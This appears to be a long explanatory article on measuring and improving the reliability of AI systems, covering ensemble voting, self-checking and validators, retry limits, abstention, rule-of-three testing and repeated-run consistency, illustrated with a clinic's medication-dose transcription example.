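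Sampling one model repeatedly can still help. Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 method called self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts and raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points. Many arithmetic errors are slips that the model doesn't repeat. The gain is evidence that errors partly differ between attempts, which is a much weaker condition than independence.

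The paper's own measurements contradict its assumption. It reports an error correlation of 0.42, which fell to 0.18 when the system made the word choices more random, and to about 0.08 when it used models from different companies. Its theorem for correlated errors puts the error rate at up to:

(1 − correlation) × error rate if independent + correlation × error rate of one call

With a correlation of 0.08, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 per cent. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. The paper says the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this seems to be an algebra error. Solving the same formula correctly for 13 calls gives a limit of about 0.00005.

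Patel and colleagues present 3.4 errors per million as a result from three business uses, but according to an appendix, such figures follow directly from the formula for independent errors. For 13 calls with a 5 per cent error rate, that formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4. The system also starts with only five calls and, in the published procedure, accepts any answer that gets at least 60 per cent of the votes. Three wrong votes out of five would therefore be enough for it to accept a wrong answer without making the remaining eight calls. By the paper's own arithmetic, that happens about 1,160 times per million.

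Von Neumann's warning about the voting device also applies here. The system decides which answers agree by turning them into lists of numbers and grouping those that are similar, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer. But "Take 15 mg every morning" and "Take 50 mg every morning" are also very similar sentences. If the system grouped them, it would treat them as agreeing and leave a language model to choose between them.

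### When voting helps

Voting gives the right answer on a particular input only if that answer gets the most votes, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee. The right answer doesn't always need a majority. It can win with 40 per cent of the votes if several wrong answers get 20 per cent each. Voting therefore works best when the components' errors are spread across many different wrong answers. A tempting wrong answer such as "fifty" concentrates the errors and makes voting less reliable.

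The components should also be about equally accurate, unless the weaker ones fail on different inputs. Developers can check this before they pay for a panel. They need a few hundred inputs with known answers, and should count how often each component fails and how often several fail on the same input. If the vote doesn't clearly beat the best component on new inputs, they should use that component alone.

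Adding a different source of information usually makes errors more independent than adding a different brand of model does. Three speech recognisers processing the same noisy recording can all get the same word wrong because of the noise. If the clinic's doctors also type each prescription into a records system, the typed dose may be wrong too, but probably not because "fifteen" sounds like "fifty".

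Even when a vote is no more accurate than the best single model, disagreement can show which answers to check. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when they were split. The clinic could send the doctor every note on which its recognisers disagree. She would then see many of the errors, but she wouldn't see a note on which all three had made the same mistake and written "fifty".

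## Can an automatic check catch the remaining errors?

The clinic could add a checker to catch mistakes that all its recognisers share. A checker is a program or model that accepts or rejects each note before the patient gets it. Its two error rates are the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs it rejects. A developer needs to know both, because a checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

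### GPT-4 as its own judge

Blocksworld is a simple planning puzzle in which the player moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these problems. GPT-4's first plan was valid for 40 of them.

The researchers then let GPT-4 revise its plans for up to 15 rounds in two set-ups. In one, an ordinary program called VAL checked each plan against the rules and goal of the puzzle and listed any mistakes. In the other, GPT-4 checked its own plan and explained what was wrong with it. In both, the revisions stopped as soon as the checker accepted a plan.

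| Set-up | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | No plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, no check | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-4 judges its own plans | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| VAL judges the plans | 88 | 0 | 12 |

At the end of the self-judging loop, 55 of the 100 plans were valid. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans (84 per cent) and rejected one of the 55 valid ones (2 per cent). Of the 92 plans it accepted, 59 per cent were valid, compared with 55 per cent of all 100, so its verdicts were of very little use. The revisions seem to have helped more, since they raised the number of valid plans from 40 to 55, though Valmeekam and colleagues note that having several attempts may explain the increase.

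The 84 per cent figure covers only final plans, so it leaves out the invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected and sent back for revision. The loop took about 3.5 rounds per problem, so GPT-4 must have rejected roughly 250 plans. If nearly all of those were invalid, its false acceptance rate on a single check could have been as low as 13 per cent. Even at that rate, a model that keeps producing invalid plans has about an even chance of getting one accepted within five rounds.

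GPT-4 could often correct a plan after a reliable program had flagged it as wrong. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 used feedback from one such program, VAL, to solve 82 per cent of 50 Blocksworld problems that it had previously failed, and 70 per cent of 50 delivery-planning problems.

Self-checking can also fail by rejecting correct answers. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, in which the model accepted only two of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones. Its overall accuracy as a judge was 79.6 per cent, barely above the 79.4 per cent it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

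### Newer studies of self-checking

Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since then, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, they accepted 71 per cent of their wrong answers.

All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, even though the researchers hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each model was in general. This is probably because checking an image often means solving the same problem again. When the models answered the question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79 per cent of the time. In a five-round loop, between 67 and 96 per cent of initially wrong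 answers ended up wrong but accepted, depending on the set of questions, and at most 6 per cent ended up corrected.

Asking the model a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. In a trial, this caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12 per cent of the right ones. The clinic could try something similar by asking a model only which number comes before "milligrams" in the audio, without showing it the note.

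Models sometimes judge their own work as strictly as other models' work, or more strictly. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were stricter with proofs from their own model families than with others. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that judges that could see the reasoning behind an answer treated their own answers much like another model's, and that persuasive reasoning misled them in both cases. Hiding the reasoning from the judge may therefore help more than using a different model as the judge.

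The balance between the two error rates also varies. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results from mathematics, where one language model accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Another model, trained to score answers, accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. The wrong answers in the second test were right answers that had been deliberately altered, and these may be easier to spot than natural mistakes.

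The best evidence on recent leading models concerns a slightly different job, writing programs that check solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, such as fixing a bug or handling a bank customer's request, then ran each program on solutions the model had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first when all the models used the same supporting software. Its programs rejected 94.6 per cent of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4 per cent of the valid ones. Every other model's programs were also better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones.

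Most false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one case, a bank's rules allowed the agent to look up a customer's past disputes, but GPT-6 Astra left that lookup off its list of permitted operations. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions because they included the lookup. The model's own test solution had also left it out, so the test could not have exposed the mistake. Yin and colleagues suggest testing a checker on at least one solution known to be right, and then on other solutions that the task allows. The clinic could easily do this with old notes that a bilingual doctor has approved, including some with unusual wording.

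### Why retrying has a ceiling

False rejections can do harm even when the system can try again. If a developer lets a model produce answers until the checker accepts one, even a weak model will usually produce a right answer eventually, but the checker may accept a wrong one first.

Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the checker accepts a right answer with a probability of 30 per cent and a wrong one with a probability of 14 per cent (0.70 × 0.20). The share of accepted answers that are right is:

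0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.14) = 0.68

More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't change this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a task where every attempt has the same chances:

chance of ending with a right answer = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, s is the chance that it is accepted at all, and N is the number of attempts. In the example, the result is 30 per cent after one attempt, 64 per cent after five and 68 per cent after ten, where it stays. A checker that accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers instead of 20 would raise this limit to 81 per cent.

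Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retrying less attractive. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, modelled this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, writing short programs. They treated 58 per cent of tasks as easy and 42 per cent as hard. The model solves an easy task 87 per cent of the time and a hard one 13 per cent of the time. The checker accepts all right programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following chances that the process ends at each attempt:

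| Attempt | Ends with a right program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

By the third attempt, most of the easy tasks have dropped out, and the checker is more likely to accept a wrong program than a right one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, the developer shouldn't use the model for this at all.

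The researchers found the same pattern in real programs. When a wrong program was counted as four times as harmful as a right one was useful, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. They checked the programs with a set of published tests and used a much larger set to find out which accepted programs were right. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the published tests contained only whole numbers.

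For some weaker models, the ceiling was lower than the success rate of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so retrying could not have closed the gap. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. The tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but subtler ones. If the weak model solved 10 per cent of tasks and the strong one 90 per cent, then at these rates 88 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, and 97 per cent of the strong model's. A developer who installs a better model therefore has to measure again how often the checker accepts wrong programs.

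Asking several judges, or one judge several times, raises the ceiling only if it keeps out wrong answers more than right ones. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls, drawn from a pool of eight language models. On a set of mathematics problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the right answers (95.5 per cent instead of 93.1) and more of the wrong ones (53.4 instead of 50.7), and the final results hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, another case of shared errors. On a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and added nearly 5 percentage points to the success rate when the model had 64 attempts.

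False rejections matter most when there is no second attempt. A software agent in Iyengar's data fixed 32.5 per cent of reported bugs at the first attempt. When a language model screened the fixes, it rejected some that worked, and the share of bugs with a working, accepted fix fell to 25.1 per cent. Screening may still be worthwhile if a bad fix does serious damage, but Iyengar scores a bad fix the same as no fix. He recommends using a small trial with known answers to choose the number of attempts and the strictness of the checker. This method did better overall than any fixed rule he tested, though the data came mostly from older models.

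Retrying also can't fix a mistake made earlier in the chain. If the transcript wrongly contains "fifty", a checker that compares the clinic's note with it would reject the right dose, no matter how many times the language model rewrites the summary.

### Exact validators and limits on what a model may do

For some properties, a program can check the output exactly. VAL never approved a plan that broke the puzzle's rules, so its false acceptance rate was zero and false acceptances no longer limited how much retries could help. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review written mainly for robotics, Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out that the protection from such a check doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. A worse model would leave more problems unsolved, but the robot would still receive only valid plans.

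A validator catches only the errors it was written to check for. A plan can follow every rule of Blocksworld and still fail because the robot drops a block. The program that compares the clinic's dose with the tablet count would accept "ten tablets, 50 mg", which is consistent but wrong for this patient.

Validators can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Before testing any models, Yin and colleagues examined the validators for existing sets of test tasks and had to drop 45 of 267 tasks because of defects. In 35 of those 45, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Other researchers had been using these validators to decide whether AI agents had succeeded.

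A system can limit what the model can do instead of judging each output. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions filters that remove banned words from suggested emails and rules that keep a prediction within a fixed range. The limits can depend on the situation, so a driverless train might allow fewer mistakes from its obstacle detector at high speed. In robotics, some filters alter an unsafe command as the robot carries it out. Samani and Atkeson warn that such a filter blocks only the dangers its model of the robot predicts.

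For the clinic, a professional translator could write a few dozen Spanish sentences with blanks, and the software could limit the model to choosing sentences and filling in the blanks. The model then couldn't invent an instruction or garble the grammar. It could still put 50 in the blank for the dose, unless the software took that number directly from the prescription the doctor typed.

A checker can also monitor the effect of an output rather than the output itself. If a learned model controls a train's speed, a separate safety controller can apply the brakes when a motion sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve. The controller doesn't need to calculate the right speed, and the sensor is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the model. This works only if the effect shows up in time to act, which it wouldn't if a patient took the wrong dose at home.

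### Fallback and abstention

Once a system has detected a problem, it needs a fallback, such as a simpler method that does the job less well but more safely. If a train's laser scanner fails, the train can continue on cameras alone, at a lower speed and a greater distance from obstacles. If an email program's suggestion service breaks down, the program still sends email. The system has to switch early enough for the fallback to work, since braking won't help a train that is already too close to an obstacle.

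Unusual inputs can trigger the switch before the model produces any output. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of dark or blurred camera images, on which an obstacle detector is likely to do badly. The clinic could measure the background noise in each recording and send the noisiest ones to an interpreter, if one is available.

A system can abstain when it has no fallback or can't determine which action is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that researchers usually judge a system that abstains by its error rate on the cases it answers. That rate means little without the share of cases answered, because a system can look accurate by answering only the easiest questions.

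Samani and Atkeson use KnowNo, a planner for robots, to show how abstention can come with a guarantee. A language model proposes several next actions and scores how likely each is to be right. The robot keeps every action whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one action qualifies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose. For example, if someone says "Bring me the cup" and there is a red cup and a blue one on the table, both actions would probably reach the threshold, so the robot would ask which cup the person meant.

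The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the developers collect 99 example instructions for which they know the right action, and want the robot's list to include the right action 90 per cent of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. For each example, they record the score that the model gave to the right action.
2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. They set the threshold at the tenth lowest score.

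If a new instruction is of the same kind as the examples, the score of its right action is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions before, between or after the 99 recorded scores. The robot discards the right action in the ten positions below the threshold and keeps it in the other 90. The calculation holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. With poor scores, the threshold would be low, so the robot would keep many actions and ask a lot of questions.

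The guarantee assumes that the new instructions resemble the examples and that the user picks the right action when asked. Someone who calibrates the robot in one kitchen and then moves it to another, or replaces the language model, can no longer rely on the 90 per cent.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all instructions, including those where the robot asks for help. Suppose the robot asks for help on 60 out of 100 instructions and acts alone on the other 40. All ten failures could be among those 40, so the robot could be wrong a quarter of the time when it acts alone. Other methods of abstention directly limit the error rate on the cases they answer, though they too assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

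The clinic could calibrate its recogniser the same way, using recordings with known doses. If both "fifteen" and "fifty" reached the threshold, the software would ask the doctor which she had said. If the recogniser gave "fifty" a high score and "fifteen" almost none, the software would print the wrong dose without asking, and the guarantee would still hold as long as this happened rarely enough. A clinic that can't accept one wrong dose in ten could raise the guarantee to 99.9 per cent, but the same method would then need at least 999 examples, and the software would probably ask about most notes.

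### Changing how much a system relies on a model

All these measures change how much a system depends on its model. Samani and Atkeson sort such changes into six kinds, each of which requires another part of the system to take over some of the work.

| Kind | What the system decides | What it needs | How the clinic might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the model or another source does the job | Another source | Give noisy recordings to an interpreter |
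| Influence | How much weight the model's output gets | Other information to combine with it | Trust the typed dose more than the transcribed one |
| Invocation | When to ask the model for something new | A way to carry on without it | Request a summary only for long instructions |
| Oversight | Whether to check an output before using it | A way to check | Check every note that contains a dose |
| Persistence | Whether an output already in use stays in use | A way to carry on without that output | Withdraw a stored translation after a complaint |
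| Latitude | Which options the model may choose from | A way to enforce the limit without the model | Allow only approved Spanish sentences |

The same model can be useful or harmful depending on these choices. In one simulated search for household objects, a robot statistically combined a language model's knowledge of where people usually keep things with its own observations. This cut planning and search time by 63 per cent compared with a robot that lacked this knowledge. When the language model instead updated the robot's beliefs about where things were, the robot failed in three of five trials.

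Samani and Atkeson argue that a system should keep adjusting how much it relies on a model as it collects evidence about that model. In the Blocksworld study, they calculate that checking the 100 final plans with GPT-4 would have kept the robot from carrying out seven invalid plans, but would have required 100 checks and rejected one valid plan. The cost rule determines whether the checks are worthwhile. A system that records these numbers can start or stop checking as they change, for example after a model update.

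A few comparisons support the idea. CALIPER, a program that searches for good designs, tests a language model's suggestions against measurements before using them. When the suggestions were good, it did as well as a version that always followed them, and when they were bad, it did better. In another study, a program solving Sudoku puzzles learned when it could skip a reliable but resource-intensive check, and was nearly as accurate as if it had checked every move. Samani and Atkeson also cite BORA, which found results up to 67 per cent better than a method that used a language model alone. This is weaker evidence because BORA also uses a conventional search program, which may account for most of the gain. Samani and Atkeson call the research limited, and most of the examples come from simulations or technical searches where the system soon learns whether a suggestion was good.

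Reducing checks also removes the evidence needed to decide whether to bring them back. If the clinic stops checking notes because they have been good for months, it won't notice when an update makes them worse. The review therefore recommends checking a random sample even when the model seems reliable, and weighting the results so that they represent all the outputs.

Suppose the clinic produces 1,000 notes. It checks all 100 that its software flags as doubtful and finds 30 errors. It also checks a random one in 20 of the other 900, or 45 notes, and finds two more. Each of those two stands for about 20 errors among the unflagged notes, so the clinic should estimate 30 + 2 × 20 = 70 errors, or 7 per cent. Dividing the 32 errors it found by the 145 notes it checked would give 22 per cent, and counting only the flagged notes would miss more than half of the errors. If another language model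 checks the sample and makes the same mistakes as the first, the clinic will underestimate its error rate and may rely on the system too much.

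## How much testing shows that a system is reliable enough?

Rarer errors take more test cases to measure. The clinic could estimate an error rate of 7 per cent from 145 notes because several of them were wrong. If only one note in 1,000 has a wrong dose, 145 notes will probably contain none, so finding none is weak evidence that the system is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose the clinic tests n notes and finds no wrong dose. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The clinic can then ask how high p could be before a clean test became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5 per cent:

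(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without an error, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 3 in n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent means that a system with a higher error rate would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't follow that this particular system has a 95 per cent chance of having an error rate below 3 in n, because that chance also depends on how reliable such systems usually are.

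If a bilingual checker needs two minutes per note, the clinic can work out what each claim would cost.

| Claimed limit on wrong doses | Clean notes required | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours |

The last row is more than 50 years of full-time work for one person.

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system that gets one dose wrong per 2,000 notes has half the permitted error rate, but it would get through 3,000 notes without an error only 22 per cent of the time. A system with one wrong dose per 10,000 notes would pass 74 per cent of the time. The clinic can allow one error if it tests about 4,700 notes, or two if it tests about 6,300. It has to choose the number of notes and the number of permitted errors in advance, because a tester who keeps adding notes until the system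 passes will approve too many bad systems.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years.

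Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If they had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars were 20 per cent safer, the same statistical approach implies that 5 billion miles would give only a 50 per cent chance of showing it. If nobody had died in Waymo's 56.7 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

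Engineers can get an answer sooner by counting crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list. He estimated that 100 cars could drive enough miles in a year, at 10,000 miles each, or 1 million in total. This is about right. Drivers report 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so the target is 1.6 million crash-free miles, or 0.8 million if the human rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Kalra and Paddock also thought that crash and injury rates could be tested within a few million miles if the cars drove perfectly. Google's test cars had been in 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles by then, so a realistic test would have to be longer.

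Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that self-driving cars will have them too. But the share of crashes that are fatal could still change. If self-driving cars crashed half as often but each crash was three times as likely to be fatal, deaths would rise by 50 per cent while the crash rate showed only an improvement. The clinic would take a similar risk if it counted all translation errors and assumed that a fixed share of them were wrong doses.

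### Software that should almost never fail

Even a very large test can't show that flight software is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate.

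Developers can also measure how quickly a program improves as they fix bugs and project the trend forward, but reaching the required reliability can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and the 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

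The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days for a system that receives one a month. Butler and Finelli dismissed this exception as irrelevant to flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

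Butler and Finelli briefly mention the cost of deciding whether each test output is correct, which matters more for language models. A clinic that uses a language model to write 50 notes a day could generate 3,000 test notes overnight, equivalent to 60 days of use, but somebody would then have to check each one. That checking would be nearly the whole cost of the test. An automatic checker would reduce the cost but add its own errors. If it accepted one in five wrong notes, the clinic would have to test 3,750 notes to support the claim that 3,000 would support if every wrong note were caught.

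### When the trials don't count in full

The rule of three assumes, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, that the tests are a random sample of what the system will encounter in use, run in a faithful copy of its surroundings, with every result judged correctly. Trying the system on whatever inputs are available is not random sampling. The future also has to resemble the past (a later section covers inputs that drift and answer keys that are wrong).

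Failures may also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues found in the monthly Californian driving data that Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month. If disengagements were independent, this would be weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after allowing for that, the trend could easily have been chance. For Pony AI the variation was three times as large, though its improvement was strong enough to remain evident after the same correction.

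The clinic could make this mistake by taking 300 notes from each of ten doctors and treating them as 3,000 separate trials. A doctor with an unusual accent may repeatedly cause an error that the other nine never cause. If errors within one doctor's notes had a correlation of only 0.01, the 3,000 notes would count as roughly 750 independent ones under the survey formula used earlier for voting models. A test with no errors would then support a limit of 1 in 250, not 1 in 1,000. Recruiting more doctors would help more than collecting more notes from the same ten.

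### What engineers add to the tests

Airliners seem, from their safety record, to meet their one-in-a-billion target, so engineers must get their confidence from something besides tests. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers also examine how the software works and how it could go wrong. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 per cent.

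Suppose that this examination leaves the engineers 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults. After n hours of testing without a failure, they can expect about another 10n hours without one. Very few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the engineers might need confidence in only 100,000 failure-free hours, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. If the first year is successful, it provides evidence for the second, when more aircraft are flying.

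Early passengers bear more risk under this scheme. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this because the estimated risk is tolerable in every period. A more serious difficulty is that nearly all the confidence comes from examining the design rather than from testing. If the initial 95 per cent is right, then before anyone runs a test the software already has at least a 95 per cent chance of never failing. In the worst case, n hours without failure raise the chance of surviving the next 10n hours only to about 96 per cent.

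Nobody can examine a language model this thoroughly, so Bloomfield and Rushby want a simpler guard around it. In principle, the guard also reduces the testing needed. If the clinic's model gives a wrong dose in at most one note in 1,000, and the guard misses at most one wrong dose in 1,000, a wrong dose reaches a patient in at most one note in a million. Two tests of 3,000 cases each would seem to replace one test of 3 million.

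But the second test needs 3,000 wrong doses that the model actually produced. At one per 1,000 notes, the clinic would have to generate 3 million notes to collect them. It could invent wrong doses instead, but the guard might find those easier to catch. The guard therefore reduces the testing needed only if it is simple enough for engineers to establish what it will catch by reading its code, as they could with a program that compares the dose with the tablet count. Some guards can't be that simple. A guard that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian has to recognise pedestrians, so it probably needs machine learning too.

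Testing is still useful at lower levels of reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest", and one wrong dose in 1,000 is modest in this sense. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers should measure software reliability where they can, though this won't be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows them may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

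### What an average hides

A long test can establish an average error rate without showing how the errors are distributed. Suppose one agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing any task on each attempt, while another passes the same 90 per cent of tasks every time and always fails the rest. Both average 90 per cent. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first passes all eight attempts on about 43 per cent of tasks (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43) and the second on 90 per cent.

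If an agent always fails the same tasks, an employer can give those tasks to people. This is not possible with an agent that may fail any task on any day, including one it passed yesterday. Both agents can have steady average scores across runs. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.0, 49.3 and 50.6 per cent on three runs of the whole set, although its results on individual tasks varied substantially.

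Real agents fall between the two extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave models each financial auditing task eight times. The last column below shows the results we would expect if every task were equally hard for the model and every attempt were independent.

| Model | Passes one attempt | Passes all eight | Expected if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
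| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33% | 2% | 0.01% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | under 0.01% |

GLM-5.2 has the lowest average of the five models, but it passed more tasks eight times in a row than GPT-6 Astra did. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are 3 points apart on a single attempt and 13 points apart when a task must be passed eight times in a row. A buyer who saw only the averages would probably treat Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 as equals and never consider GLM-5.2.

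GPT-6 Astra passed 76 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13 per cent on all eight. A company with an exact validator could let it try each task up to eight times and get a right answer on about three-quarters of them. Without one, the company could rely on it only for the 13 per cent.

The same model can be far more consistent on other work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. It fully solved 42 tasks on all five runs, two on four runs and six on none. If the same number of failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, it would have solved only about half of the tasks on all five runs. A consistency result therefore applies to one model on one kind of task, and a developer can't assume that a model will be as consistent in a clinic as it was on a benchmark.

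A single run can also hide a large difference between models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had first-run scores too close to separate statistically. But when each model was run three times, Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in every run, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. Opus 5 also outperformed the older Opus 4.8, but the gap did not hold when the researchers repeated the test about a day later. They couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or its results simply varied that much.

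A few repeats are still weak evidence that an agent is reliable. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, an agent that passes the same task five times out of five could have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Eight passes out of eight raise that lower limit to 69 per cent. Showing that an agent passes one particular task at least 90 per cent of the time takes 29 passes in a row.

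A system that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. When *Into the Unknown* (2026) used language models to grade research papers, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 per cent of them the same overall grade on all four runs, compared with 57.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On some of the later decisions, Astra's results were perfectly consistent partly because it passed no papers. The researchers therefore checked its grades against experts' criticisms.

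### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to measure what accuracy leaves out, using twelve metrics across four dimensions taken from safety engineering.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
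| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Calibration means that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so when it is 80 per cent confident, it is right 80 per cent of the time.

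The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, is the simulated customer service test with 26 usable tasks. The researchers also reworded each instruction five times, made tools fail on purpose, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was.

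Each task's outcome consistency score is (2 × success rate − 1)². A task that an agent completes in all five of five runs, or in none of them, scores 1. A task completed four times scores 0.36, and one completed three times scores 0.04. In the long run, the two 90 per cent agents described above would score 0.64 and 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

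Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. They handled broken tools well, but several did much worse on GAIA when someone reworded the request.

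Better calibration didn't always help with individual tasks. On GAIA, recent models were better than earlier ones at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, for most models, accepting only the most confident answers would have worked no better than choosing answers at random. Similarly, a clinic that sent a doctor the notes its model was least confident about could catch no more errors than if it had picked the notes at random.

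The headline finding of slow progress depends partly on how the researchers calculated the overall score. That score leaves out safety, one of the dimensions that improved most. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models, so they could hardly rise. The score also marks an agent down for reaching the right answer by a different route, which matters to an auditor but not to a patient reading a note. The finding that outcome consistency barely improved is stronger because it doesn't have these problems.

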